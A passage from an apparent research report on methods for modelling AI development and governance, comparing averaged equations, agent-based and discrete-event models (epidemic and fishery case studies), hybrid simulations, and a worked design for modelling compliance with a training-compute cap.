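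Language models raise a different difficulty because their training text may include the theory being tested. A model told to play a laboratory may reproduce accounts of AI races from its training text, and its agreement with race theory would then not be independent support. The modeller's wording also strongly affects the model's choices. Pham and colleagues told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, and changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference.

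Still, language models can replay the same situation thousands of times, which makes them useful for finding faults in a game before people play it. They are also the right subjects for studying how AI agents will act. If companies delegate negotiations or research decisions to such agents, it won't matter whether the agents resemble people, but researchers would need to test them with the same models and instructions the companies use.

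Role-play has some of the most realistic players and the least control. The best argument for it is that a game can reveal a mechanism missing from a model even if the game isn't representative, because one plausible example is enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, firms can't steal from each other, but theft was among the most common events in *Intelligence Rising*. A modeller could add theft to the model and work out whether two firms would still be willing to keep pace with safety. The size of the effect would depend on how often theft succeeds, which has to be estimated from security data rather than from a facilitator's dice rolls.

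## What happens when the same system is modelled in two ways

Two models of an AI race usually differ in several assumptions at once, so if they disagree, it is hard to tell whether the choice of paradigm is responsible. Researchers in other fields have tested this more directly by modelling the same system in two ways. *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2008) compared a model built from averaged equations with one that represents individual agents.

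After 2001, several teams modelled a smallpox attack. A model based on differential equations favoured vaccinating everyone, while two agent-based models favoured tracing and vaccinating the contacts of infected people. Critics blamed the equations for ignoring who meets whom. But the differential equation model covered 10 million people, while one of the agent-based models covered only 2,000. Rahmandad and Sterman recount that when the builders of the differential equation model used the smaller model's population, vaccination rates and attack size, they closely reproduced its results.

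### One epidemic, with averages and with individuals

The averaged model divides a population of N people into four stocks: susceptible (S), infected but without symptoms (E), ill (I), and removed through recovery or death. The number of new infections per day is

(4 × 0.05 × E + 1.25 × 0.06 × I) × S/N

People without symptoms have 4 contacts a day and infect 5% of the susceptible people they meet. Ill people have 1.25 contacts a day and infect 6%. Each stage lasts 15 days on average, so an early case infects 3 + 1.125 = 4.125 others, which is similar to smallpox.

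Rahmandad and Sterman derive this equation from a model of individuals by making everyone identical, letting everyone meet everyone else, and replacing each chance event with its expected value. Their agent-based version reverses these steps while keeping the same average contact rates, infection risks and durations. It has 200 people, two of them infected at the start. They ran it on five kinds of network, 1,000 times each with everyone having the same expected number of contacts and 1,000 times each with a number that varied from person to person.

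| Model | Average peak day | Ill at the peak | Ever infected | Outbreaks that died out early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged equations | 48 | 27% | 98% | None |
| Everyone linked, equal contacts | 50 | 29% | 97% | 1.8% |
| Scale-free network, varied contacts | 44 | 24% | 80% | 6.8% |
| Small-world network, equal contacts | 87 | 18% | 92% | 2.6% |
| Ring, equal contacts | 84 | 9% | 65% | 3.1% |

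On the ring, people meet only their five nearest neighbours on each side. The small-world network is a ring with 5% of its links redirected at random. Both slow the disease, because infected people keep meeting the same neighbours, many of whom already have it. When some people have more contacts than others, the most sociable catch the disease early and spread it quickly, but they also recover early, and the people who remain have fewer contacts.

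The averaged equations always produce an epidemic if each case infects more than one other person. When individuals are modelled separately, the first few cases can recover before they infect anyone. By the standard calculation for small outbreaks, the chain of infections from one initial case has about a 14% chance of dying out. The chance that the chains from both initial cases die out is about 2%, close to the 1.8% in the simulation. When Rahmandad and Sterman halved the contact rates, between 16% and 46% of outbreaks died out early, depending on the network.

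Many of the other differences are small compared with ordinary uncertainty. In the scale-free network with varied contacts, the average peak comes four days earlier than in the equations, but 95% of individual runs peak between day 4 and day 75. Estimates of how many people a smallpox case infects range from 3 to 6, and going from 3 to 6 alone moves the peak in the averaged equations from day 64 to day 36. The exceptions are the size of the peak in the two clustered networks and the total number of infections, for which the equations' result falls outside the 95% range in seven of the ten versions.

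Checking that a model's result falls inside the range of individual runs is a lenient test, because the more the runs vary, the easier it is to pass. An averaged model also does not show how wide that range is. Rahmandad and Sterman warn against using a single run of a deterministic model to decide whether hospitals have enough beds.

### A good fit and a bad policy forecast

Epidemiologists often have to estimate infection rates by fitting a model to an outbreak in progress. Rahmandad and Sterman imitated this by treating 200 agent-based runs of each version as real outbreaks and fitting the averaged equations to each run. The median R² was at least 0.985 in every version (1 would be a perfect fit).

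They then added to both models a policy that starts to reduce contacts after two confirmed cases and has cut them by 85% after ten. The table shows the average share of people ever infected under this policy.

| Network | Individual agents | Original equations | Fitted equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked, equal contacts | 21.5% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| Scale-free, varied contacts | 24.7% | 19.0% | 6.1% |
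| Small-world, equal contacts | 11.2% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Ring, equal contacts | 10.2% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

In the scale-free network, fitting made the forecast much worse. Without the policy, fewer people catch the disease in this network, and the equations can match that only if the disease is assumed to be less infectious. The median estimate is 2.3 infections per case instead of 4.125. But the most sociable people spread the disease fastest at the start, before the restrictions take effect, and the fitted equations predict slow growth in that period.

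Such differences can change which decision is best. In the scale-free network, the restrictions spare 75% of the population from infection if everyone has equal contacts, but only 59% if contacts vary. If the restrictions are justified only when they spare at least two thirds of the population, the decision depends on whether contacts vary, which the averaged equations leave out.

The policy cut infections in the original equations from 98% to 19% of the population, a larger effect than most changes to the network had. Rahmandad and Sterman point out that frightened people might reduce their contacts without being told to, so the same equations can also represent a public reaction. A modeller who spends months on a detailed network but leaves out that reaction may end up with a worse model.

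### One fishery, two explanations

The next comparison shows what modellers add when they choose their own equations. In *Explaining Puzzling Dynamics*, Morecroft and Robinson (2005) separately modelled the same imaginary fishery, Morecroft with system dynamics and Robinson with discrete-event simulation.

In Morecroft's model, the fish population grows fastest when it is medium-sized. Fishermen can see their catch but not the fish population, and they normally want a fleet 10% larger than the one they have. Ten ships and 3,370 fish stay in balance until year 10, when the fishermen begin to expand the fleet. Fish regeneration starts to fall in year 21, but the catch keeps rising until year 24. The fishermen sell ships too late, and only four fish are left in year 30.

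The fish population in Robinson's model grows by about 20% a year up to a limit of 4,000, with random variation in both growth and catch. Each year the fleet has one ship for every 22 fish caught the year before. The model starts in balance, but a run of good luck raises the catch, fishermen buy ships, and the larger fleet depletes the fish. Feedback then keeps the fishery cycling through booms and busts for centuries. Morecroft and Robinson note that a single change in the catch or the fleet would set off similar cycles in a system dynamics model.

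Robinson also found a slow decline that does not occur in a model without randomness. With the fleet fixed at 20 ships, growth and catch balance on average, yet the stock falls from 2,690 fish to about 300 over 10,000 years, which is far too slow to matter to a fishing community. Morecroft and Robinson explain that a stock that has fallen by 10% must grow by 11.1% to recover, while one that has risen by 10% needs to fall by only 9.1% to return to its starting level. This explains the decline in a typical run, but the average over many runs falls only because the 4,000-fish limit rules out the few very large populations that would otherwise make up for the many small ones.

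The fishery comparison is weaker evidence about the paradigms than the epidemic study, because the two models use different growth curves and different rules for buying ships. Morecroft could have added randomness, and Robinson could have used a curved growth function. The comparison is better evidence about modellers' habits. Morecroft looked for an explanation in feedback and Robinson looked for one in chance, and each built a model that resembled a real fishery.

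### How modellers and users work with the two methods

In *Model development in discrete-event simulation and system dynamics*, Tako and Robinson observed ten experts, five from each method, as they built models of Britain's prison population. Each expert had 60 to 90 minutes and thought aloud while working. The discrete-event modellers talked more about programming and testing, while the system dynamics modellers talked more about what the model should contain. The system dynamics modellers also considered wider aims, such as reducing crime, whereas the discrete-event modellers suggested extra detail, such as where the prisons are.

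Despite this, the ten models gave nearly the same numerical results, apart from some mistakes. The experts had all received the same diagram and data, and most followed them closely. Together with the fishery case, this suggests that much of the disagreement between paradigms comes from what modellers choose to include, though ten people and one simple task aren't enough to establish that.

Users may not notice the difference. Tako and Robinson (2009), in *Comparing discrete-event simulation and system dynamics*, showed managers on an executive MBA course a discrete-event model and a system dynamics model of the same problem. The models did not differ significantly in how well the managers understood them or how useful they found them. A policymaker's impression that a model is clear and useful therefore does little to reveal a badly chosen paradigm.

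### When averages fail

Chance matters more when a system has few actors, but the effect on an average can be small. Ozgun and Barlas (2009), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Simulation*, modelled a queue with two servers in which fewer customers join as it gets longer. The average number of customers present was 8.5 when they were modelled as individuals and 9 when they were modelled as a continuous flow, a gap of 5%. Making the system ten times larger cut the gap to 0.8%.

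The queue corrects itself because a chance crowd discourages new arrivals. But in systems where success brings more success, early luck can have lasting effects. In an epidemic model, for example, chance events among the first cases determine whether the disease spreads widely. An average over all runs mixes large outbreaks with ones that died out, so it may describe an outcome that almost never happens.

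Thresholds can make averages misleading even without randomness. Suppose one industry has ten AI developers, each with a risk level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another has five developers at 0 and five at 1. The average is 0.5 in both. If only developers above 0.8 can cause a disaster, and each of them has an independent 10% chance of causing one per year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is zero in the first industry and 41% in the second.

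A model that tracks only the average could also make a policy look more effective than it is. If a rule cuts every developer's risk level by 10%, the second industry's average falls to 0.45. The five dangerous developers are still at 0.9, so the chance of a disaster is unchanged.

Two stocks, one for careful developers and one for careless ones, would be enough to model this example without agents. Rahmandad and Sterman likewise note that epidemiologists often divide their stocks by age, location or behaviour. But the modeller has to know which differences matter, and more divisions mean more numbers to estimate.

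### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI meets all of these conditions. Rahmandad and Sterman's results changed little between populations of 50 and 800 people, but only a handful of companies are near the frontier. These companies differ greatly in computing power and caution, and the most capable one may determine the danger to everyone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game. A large accident would be rare, and the first could change regulation for years. Averaging across companies is therefore a poor way to estimate the risk of disaster.

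Averages work better for research inside one company, where thousands of experiments contribute to progress and much of the luck cancels out. This is less true if a few breakthroughs account for most of the gains. The smooth takeoff equations also leave out waiting times, which is a separate problem from averaging.

The size of the errors in the epidemic study should not be applied to AI. People who recover from the simulated disease can't catch it again, so early infection of the most sociable people eventually slows its spread, whereas a company that restores a safety practice can drop it again. Companies can also watch their rivals, plan ahead and choose whom to imitate, while the simulated people have fixed links and infect each other by chance. The fishery's sudden collapse depends on a growth curve that ecologists have studied, and AI safety has no measured equivalent. The fishermen's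 mistake is easier to apply to AI, since developers who see only detected misbehaviour could also miss a worsening problem.

The failure of the fitted equations is the most worrying result for AI forecasting. Epidemiologists can compare many outbreaks, but AI forecasters have only one short history. Computing power, staff and algorithms have mostly grown together in that history, so several different models can fit it. A good fit to past progress is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict the effect of a pause or a limit on computing power. Forecasters could repeat Rahmandad and Sterman's test by simulating a few unequal companies, fitting averaged equations to the simulated history, and checking whether those equations predict how a limit affects the simulated companies.

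## Combining the paradigms in one analysis

A limit on training compute would slow capability growth, change how often companies train new AI systems and tempt some of them to cheat. No single paradigm handles all three effects well. Modellers can combine paradigms by running separate models and comparing their results, by feeding one model's output into another, or by linking models so that each feeds values to the other.

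### Types of hybrid

A hybrid model joins parts built in two or more paradigms and passes values between them. Brailsford, Eldabi and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid simulation modelling in operational research*, reviewed 139 papers on hybrid simulation from 2000 to 2016, mostly about healthcare, supply chains and manufacturing. They don't count separate models as a hybrid, even if someone compares their results. Of the 109 papers they classified by how the parts interact, eight fitted none of their four types.

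| Type | How the parts interact | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching | One main method borrows minor elements from another | 7 |
| Sequential | The parts run in a fixed order, once or repeatedly | 26 |
| Interaction | Events during the run determine which part runs next | 64 |
| Integration | The parts merge into one seamless model | 4 |

The counts partly reflect software. Brailsford and colleagues classed every model built in AnyLogic, a package that supports all three simulation methods, as interaction.

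One hybrid in the review models a hospital emergency department. After each simulated hour, the discrete-event part supplies the number of patients who have waited more than three hours. The system dynamics part uses this number to calculate how productive the doctors are, and that figure goes back into the discrete-event part. The user has to type in both values 23 times to simulate one day.

Some AI models already mix paradigms. The AI Futures Model adds a simulated training run to feedback equations, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms play a game in which stocks of capability change over time. The review covers only combinations of simulation methods, so it would exclude Fudenberg and Koh's model. In *Hybrid Modelling and Simulation (M&S)*, Mustafee, Onggo and Harper (2020) reserve the term "hybrid modelling" for broader combinations.

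Few of the papers show that their hybrid models work. Of the 109 that described an application, 24 reported a statistical validation and 11 relied on experts who judged the model plausible. Some modellers tested each part but reported no test of the links between them. Of the 100 papers that discussed input data, 40 used only illustrative data. Only three of the 139 papers described real-world use. Single-method models do little better, with earlier reviews of healthcare simulation putting their rate of real-world use at just over 5%.

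### A loop that neither part showed alone

*Using Hybrid System Dynamics and Discrete Event Simulations* (Enos and Herber, 2024) studies the IT department of a large American healthcare provider. Its discrete-event model sends high-, medium- and low-priority jobs to a team of four engineers. Its system dynamics model represents fatigue, pressure from managers and work quality.

The researchers passed values between the models by hand after each run. The discrete-event model supplied the rates at which engineers finished jobs, redid them or dropped them for something more urgent. The system dynamics model returned the effects of fatigue, which made errors more likely, and of pressure from managers, which interrupted work more often.

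In the first run, the team handled urgent jobs quickly while low-priority jobs piled up. In the second, after the researchers fed fatigue and pressure back into the simulation, engineers stopped and requeued a third more jobs. High-priority jobs took 18% longer and medium-priority jobs 125% longer, and the team finished 75% fewer low-priority jobs. Errors created new urgent work, which interrupted other jobs and led to more delay and pressure. Enos and Herber conclude that neither model alone would have shown this loop.

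That is true of the two models they built, since one had no fatigue and the other had no priorities. But a discrete-event modeller could also have made the error rate rise with queue length, which might have produced the loop without a second model. The published figures stop at the second run, so they don't show whether the delays would level off or keep growing in further rounds. They are good evidence that the link matters but weaker evidence of its size.

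### Designing a model of a compute cap

To model the effects of a cap on training compute, a modeller must first decide what the cap limits. In the design below, it limits each training run to 10^26 operations.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. A cap on single runs would leave companies free to run any number of smaller experiments. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In one of their examples, the share falls from 64% to 19%. With labour fixed, this cuts research output by 60% if the exponent on compute is 0.75, and by 42% if it is 0.45.

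Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that total training compute, counted in operations, is becoming a worse guide to capability, because reasoning training can add a lot of capability for little compute. A limit based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining would also miss these gains, since, as Kaplan notes, that measure ignores later reinforcement learning.

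**Equations for capability.** A cap directly limits compute but not improvements in algorithms, which also raise capability (Barnett, 2025). Suppose the largest runs now use 10^26 operations, and that this number would triple each year without a cap. The table shows how long effective compute takes to reach 1,000 times today's level.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Without a cap | With a cap |
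|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

The middle row uses the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the delay from a cap. A cap might also slow that improvement, because some algorithms help mainly in large runs, as Davidson discusses. If the cap cut efficiency growth from sixfold to fourfold a year, the delay would be 5.0 years instead of 3.9. In the full equations, weaker AI would also do less of the research, which would lengthen the delay further.

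**Events for training runs and accidents.** In the equations, the only effect of a smaller training run is a weaker model. But a run of fixed size also finishes sooner as a company buys more chips. A capped run that takes 90 days today would take 30 days once the company had three times as many chips. The company could then train about 12 models a year instead of four and use new algorithms in its research sooner.

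If each new model has a 2% chance of causing an accident, the yearly risk rises from 8% to 22%. But each capped model would be a smaller advance on the last and might be less dangerous. The modeller has to decide whether the risk depends on the number of models or on the size of each advance.

A game-theoretic model can represent compliance with a compute cap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that better algorithms gradually weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk. To hold capability at today's level, a regulator would have to lower the cap as efficiency rose. But smaller training runs need fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

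The next table assumes sixfold efficiency growth and a cheater willing to spend six months on a secret run. Chip numbers are in H100s, a common Nvidia model, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The detection chances are invented.

| Years after the cap starts | Cap that holds capability steady | Chips for a secret run of that size | Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters cheating |
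|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 16,000 | 80% | 0.25 times the gain |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,600 | 30% | 2.3 times the gain |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 440 | 5% | 19 times the gain |

The last column follows from a simple comparison. With detection chance d, gain G and penalty P, a company complies if

dP ≥ (1 − d)G

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. In this example, the secret site needs fewer than 10,000 chips after three months. If sites were deliberately concealed, inspectors could not rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so even the first row may be too optimistic.

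Adding more checks may not help much. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the chance of catching a violation, d, is roughly that of the weakest check, because a cheater will choose the route that check covers. If three checks would catch 90%, 80% and 30% of violations, d is about 30%, and improving the best check to 99% would not raise it.

Whether a company complies also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the penalty is twice G, and cheating becomes twice as valuable when a rival cheats. A company that expects its rival to comply will comply if d is at least a third, while one that expects its rival to cheat will comply only if d is at least a half. Between those values, full compliance and universal cheating are both equilibria.

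Combining the equations with the game therefore reveals a trade-off for the regulator. Legal capability grows sixfold a year if the cap stays fixed, but lowering the cap makes it harder to enforce. backslashN raises a related worry about Plan A, a proposed policy that would make algorithmic advances public because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If most recent Claude models needed no more than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to use these advances, or may already be.

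The game-theoretic model is enough if there are only a handful of developers. If a dangerous run needs only 440 chips, far more organisations could afford one, and the modeller might add agents who differ in resources and caution and copy one another's evasion methods. Saremi (2018), in *Hybrid Simulation Model for Failure Awareness in Open Software Development*, similarly uses system dynamics for a crowdsourcing platform, discrete events for its tasks and agents for its workers.

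### Joining the parts

The parts of the compute-cap model would exchange these values:

| From | To | Values passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Events | Algorithmic efficiency at the start of each run, and the number of chips |
| Events | Equations | Capability of each finished model, and time lost after accidents |
| Equations | Game | Gain from breaking the cap, and chips needed for a secret run |
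| Events | Game | Inspection results, and accidents that change companies' view of the danger |
| Game | Events | Size of the next run, legal or secret |

The modeller builds the equations first because every other part depends on their output. The game should probably come next, since widespread cheating could cancel the cap's effect. Training runs and accidents follow, and agents come last. At each stage, the modeller can switch off the new part and check that the model reproduces its earlier result. For example, with full compliance, no accidents and very short runs, the combined model should give the same dates as the equations alone. This tests the links between the parts, which were left unchecked in many of the reviewed hybrids.

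The modeller should also check whether each part affects the choice of policy, by replacing the game with a fixed compliance rate, the events with average rates, or the agents with one typical developer. If the best choice of cap stays the same across plausible settings, the simpler version is enough, even if a predicted date moves by two months.

### Policies that hold up across many models

Testing a combined model doesn't settle whether its structure is right. Methods for decision-making under deep uncertainty are meant for cases where people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. Analysts use them to look for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures, rather than the policy that is best in the most likely one.

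Analysts start by listing the uncertainties, the available policies, the relationships in the model and the outcomes people care about. They run the policies through thousands of scenarios to find where each fails. They then use a search program to look for policies that can't be improved on one outcome without doing worse on another, and test these on a larger set of scenarios.

One proposal would apply this approach to AI governance with an agent-based model of developers, regulators and the public. It would cover uncertainties such as the speed of an intelligence explosion and the number of secret AGI projects, and policies such as chip monitoring, audits and licences. The proposal is a rough outline with no results yet.

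An invented example with two policies shows what the method can and can't settle. The figures are years of delay before dangerous AI arrives.

| Scenario | Fixed cap | Falling cap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow algorithmic progress, good detection | 3 | 6 |
| Fast algorithmic progress, good detection | 1 | 4 |
| Fast algorithmic progress, poor detection | 1 | 0 |

The choice of cap depends on how the regulator defines a robust policy, and the scenarios don't determine that definition. If a robust policy must gain at least a year in every scenario, the regulator should choose the fixed cap. If it must never fall far short of the best available choice, the regulator should choose the falling cap, because its largest shortfall is one year and the fixed cap's is three.

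A policy that adapts could do better than both. The regulator could lower the cap while detection works and stop lowering it if detection begins to fail, which would give delays of 6, 4 and 1. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly calls for early action and for rules that respond to changing conditions. But successful cheating looks the same as compliance, so the regulator would need to test its inspectors, for instance by asking them to find sites that a trusted partner had hidden.

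Like Monte Carlo sampling, the method can't show the effect of a response that no scenario includes. But it lends itself to including several rival models and asking which policies work in all of them.

### A map of linked disagreements

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map of the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk. The map includes rival views but does not simulate AI development, and it builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each node is a disputed question, such as whether AI will improve itself rapidly. An arrow means that the answer to one question changes the probability of an answer to another. Users can enter their own probabilities and see how the estimated risk changes.

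*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* covers one part of the map and compares the views of the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and a generic sceptic.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will capability jump around human level, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
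| Will many comparable AI systems share the lead? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How fast will the economy double afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, after doublings of about a year | Weeks to months | Years or longer |

The map breaks these differences down into narrower questions. An intelligence explosion through software, for instance, requires that further improvements not become harder too quickly, that there be no ceiling just above human intelligence, and that progress depend mainly on intelligence instead of slow physical processes. If one person gives each condition an independent 70% chance, they get about a 34% chance of an explosion by this route. If another person agrees on two of the conditions but gives the third a 10% chance, they get about 5%, and the two can see that their disagreement is about the third condition.

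The arrows can't form a loop, so the map treats an intelligence explosion as a possible answer to a question and doesn't calculate how one would unfold. The definition of a "fundamental breakthrough" was also unsettled, although the number of breakthroughs still needed affects the chance of a sudden jump. The map is therefore more useful for locating disagreements than for forecasting, and could help a modeller choose which rival structures to simulate. A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, explores using language models to build such maps.

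### What combination costs

Each part added to a model adds parameters that someone has to estimate. Testing every combination of one high and one low value for each parameter takes 256 runs for Kwa's eight-parameter model and about 8.6 billion for the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The compute-cap design would need estimates of detection rates, penalties and the value of cheating, and there is little data on any of them.

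The parts may also update at different intervals. Suppose the equations advance a month at a time and pass on the efficiency expected on 31 March, while the event part starts a training run on 10 March. The run would then use algorithms that had not yet been invented. If companies in the game reconsider compliance only once a year, they would also react months late to a fall in detection. The usual remedy is to make the parts stop and exchange values whenever an event in one affects another, but this makes the program slower and harder to write.

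Errors can grow as they pass between parts. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of the assumed sixfold, a secret run after two years needs about 160 chips, not 440. Near a threshold, even a small error in the detection chance could switch a company from complying to cheating. The next part would then receive a different training run, and accidents from that run would feed back into the equations.

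When a hybrid model has many links between its parts, nobody may be able to explain why a result changed. Brailsford and colleagues expect clients to find it harder to trust a hybrid held together by computer code than a single model with an animated display. Specialists can check their own part and still miss a mistake in the units of values passed between parts. Logging every exchanged value helps, as does rerunning the model with one link frozen at a time.

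### Small models or detailed ones?

Brailsford and colleagues advise modellers to consider carefully whether a problem needs several methods, and suspect that some researchers chose a hybrid first and then looked for a problem to use it on. A small model is easier to criticise. Readers can redo the arithmetic behind the three-month figure above, replace the sixfold growth rate with one they find more plausible and see what changes. At threefold growth, for example, the secret site falls below 10,000 chips after five months.

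The argument for adding detail is that leaving something out is also an assumption. A model of a cap that leaves out cheating assumes 100% compliance, which is probably a worse estimate than a rough guess. A small model also can't answer some questions. The equations alone, for example, can't show whether money is better spent on finding hidden chips or on raising penalties, because they include neither.

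Detail helps most when it represents a response that could reverse the policy advice, and least when it only makes the model look more like the real industry. A modeller who builds a detailed version should also try to reproduce its main result with a few lines of arithmetic. If that fails, the result may come from a real interaction between the parts or from a programming error, and policymakers should wait to act on it until the modeller knows which.
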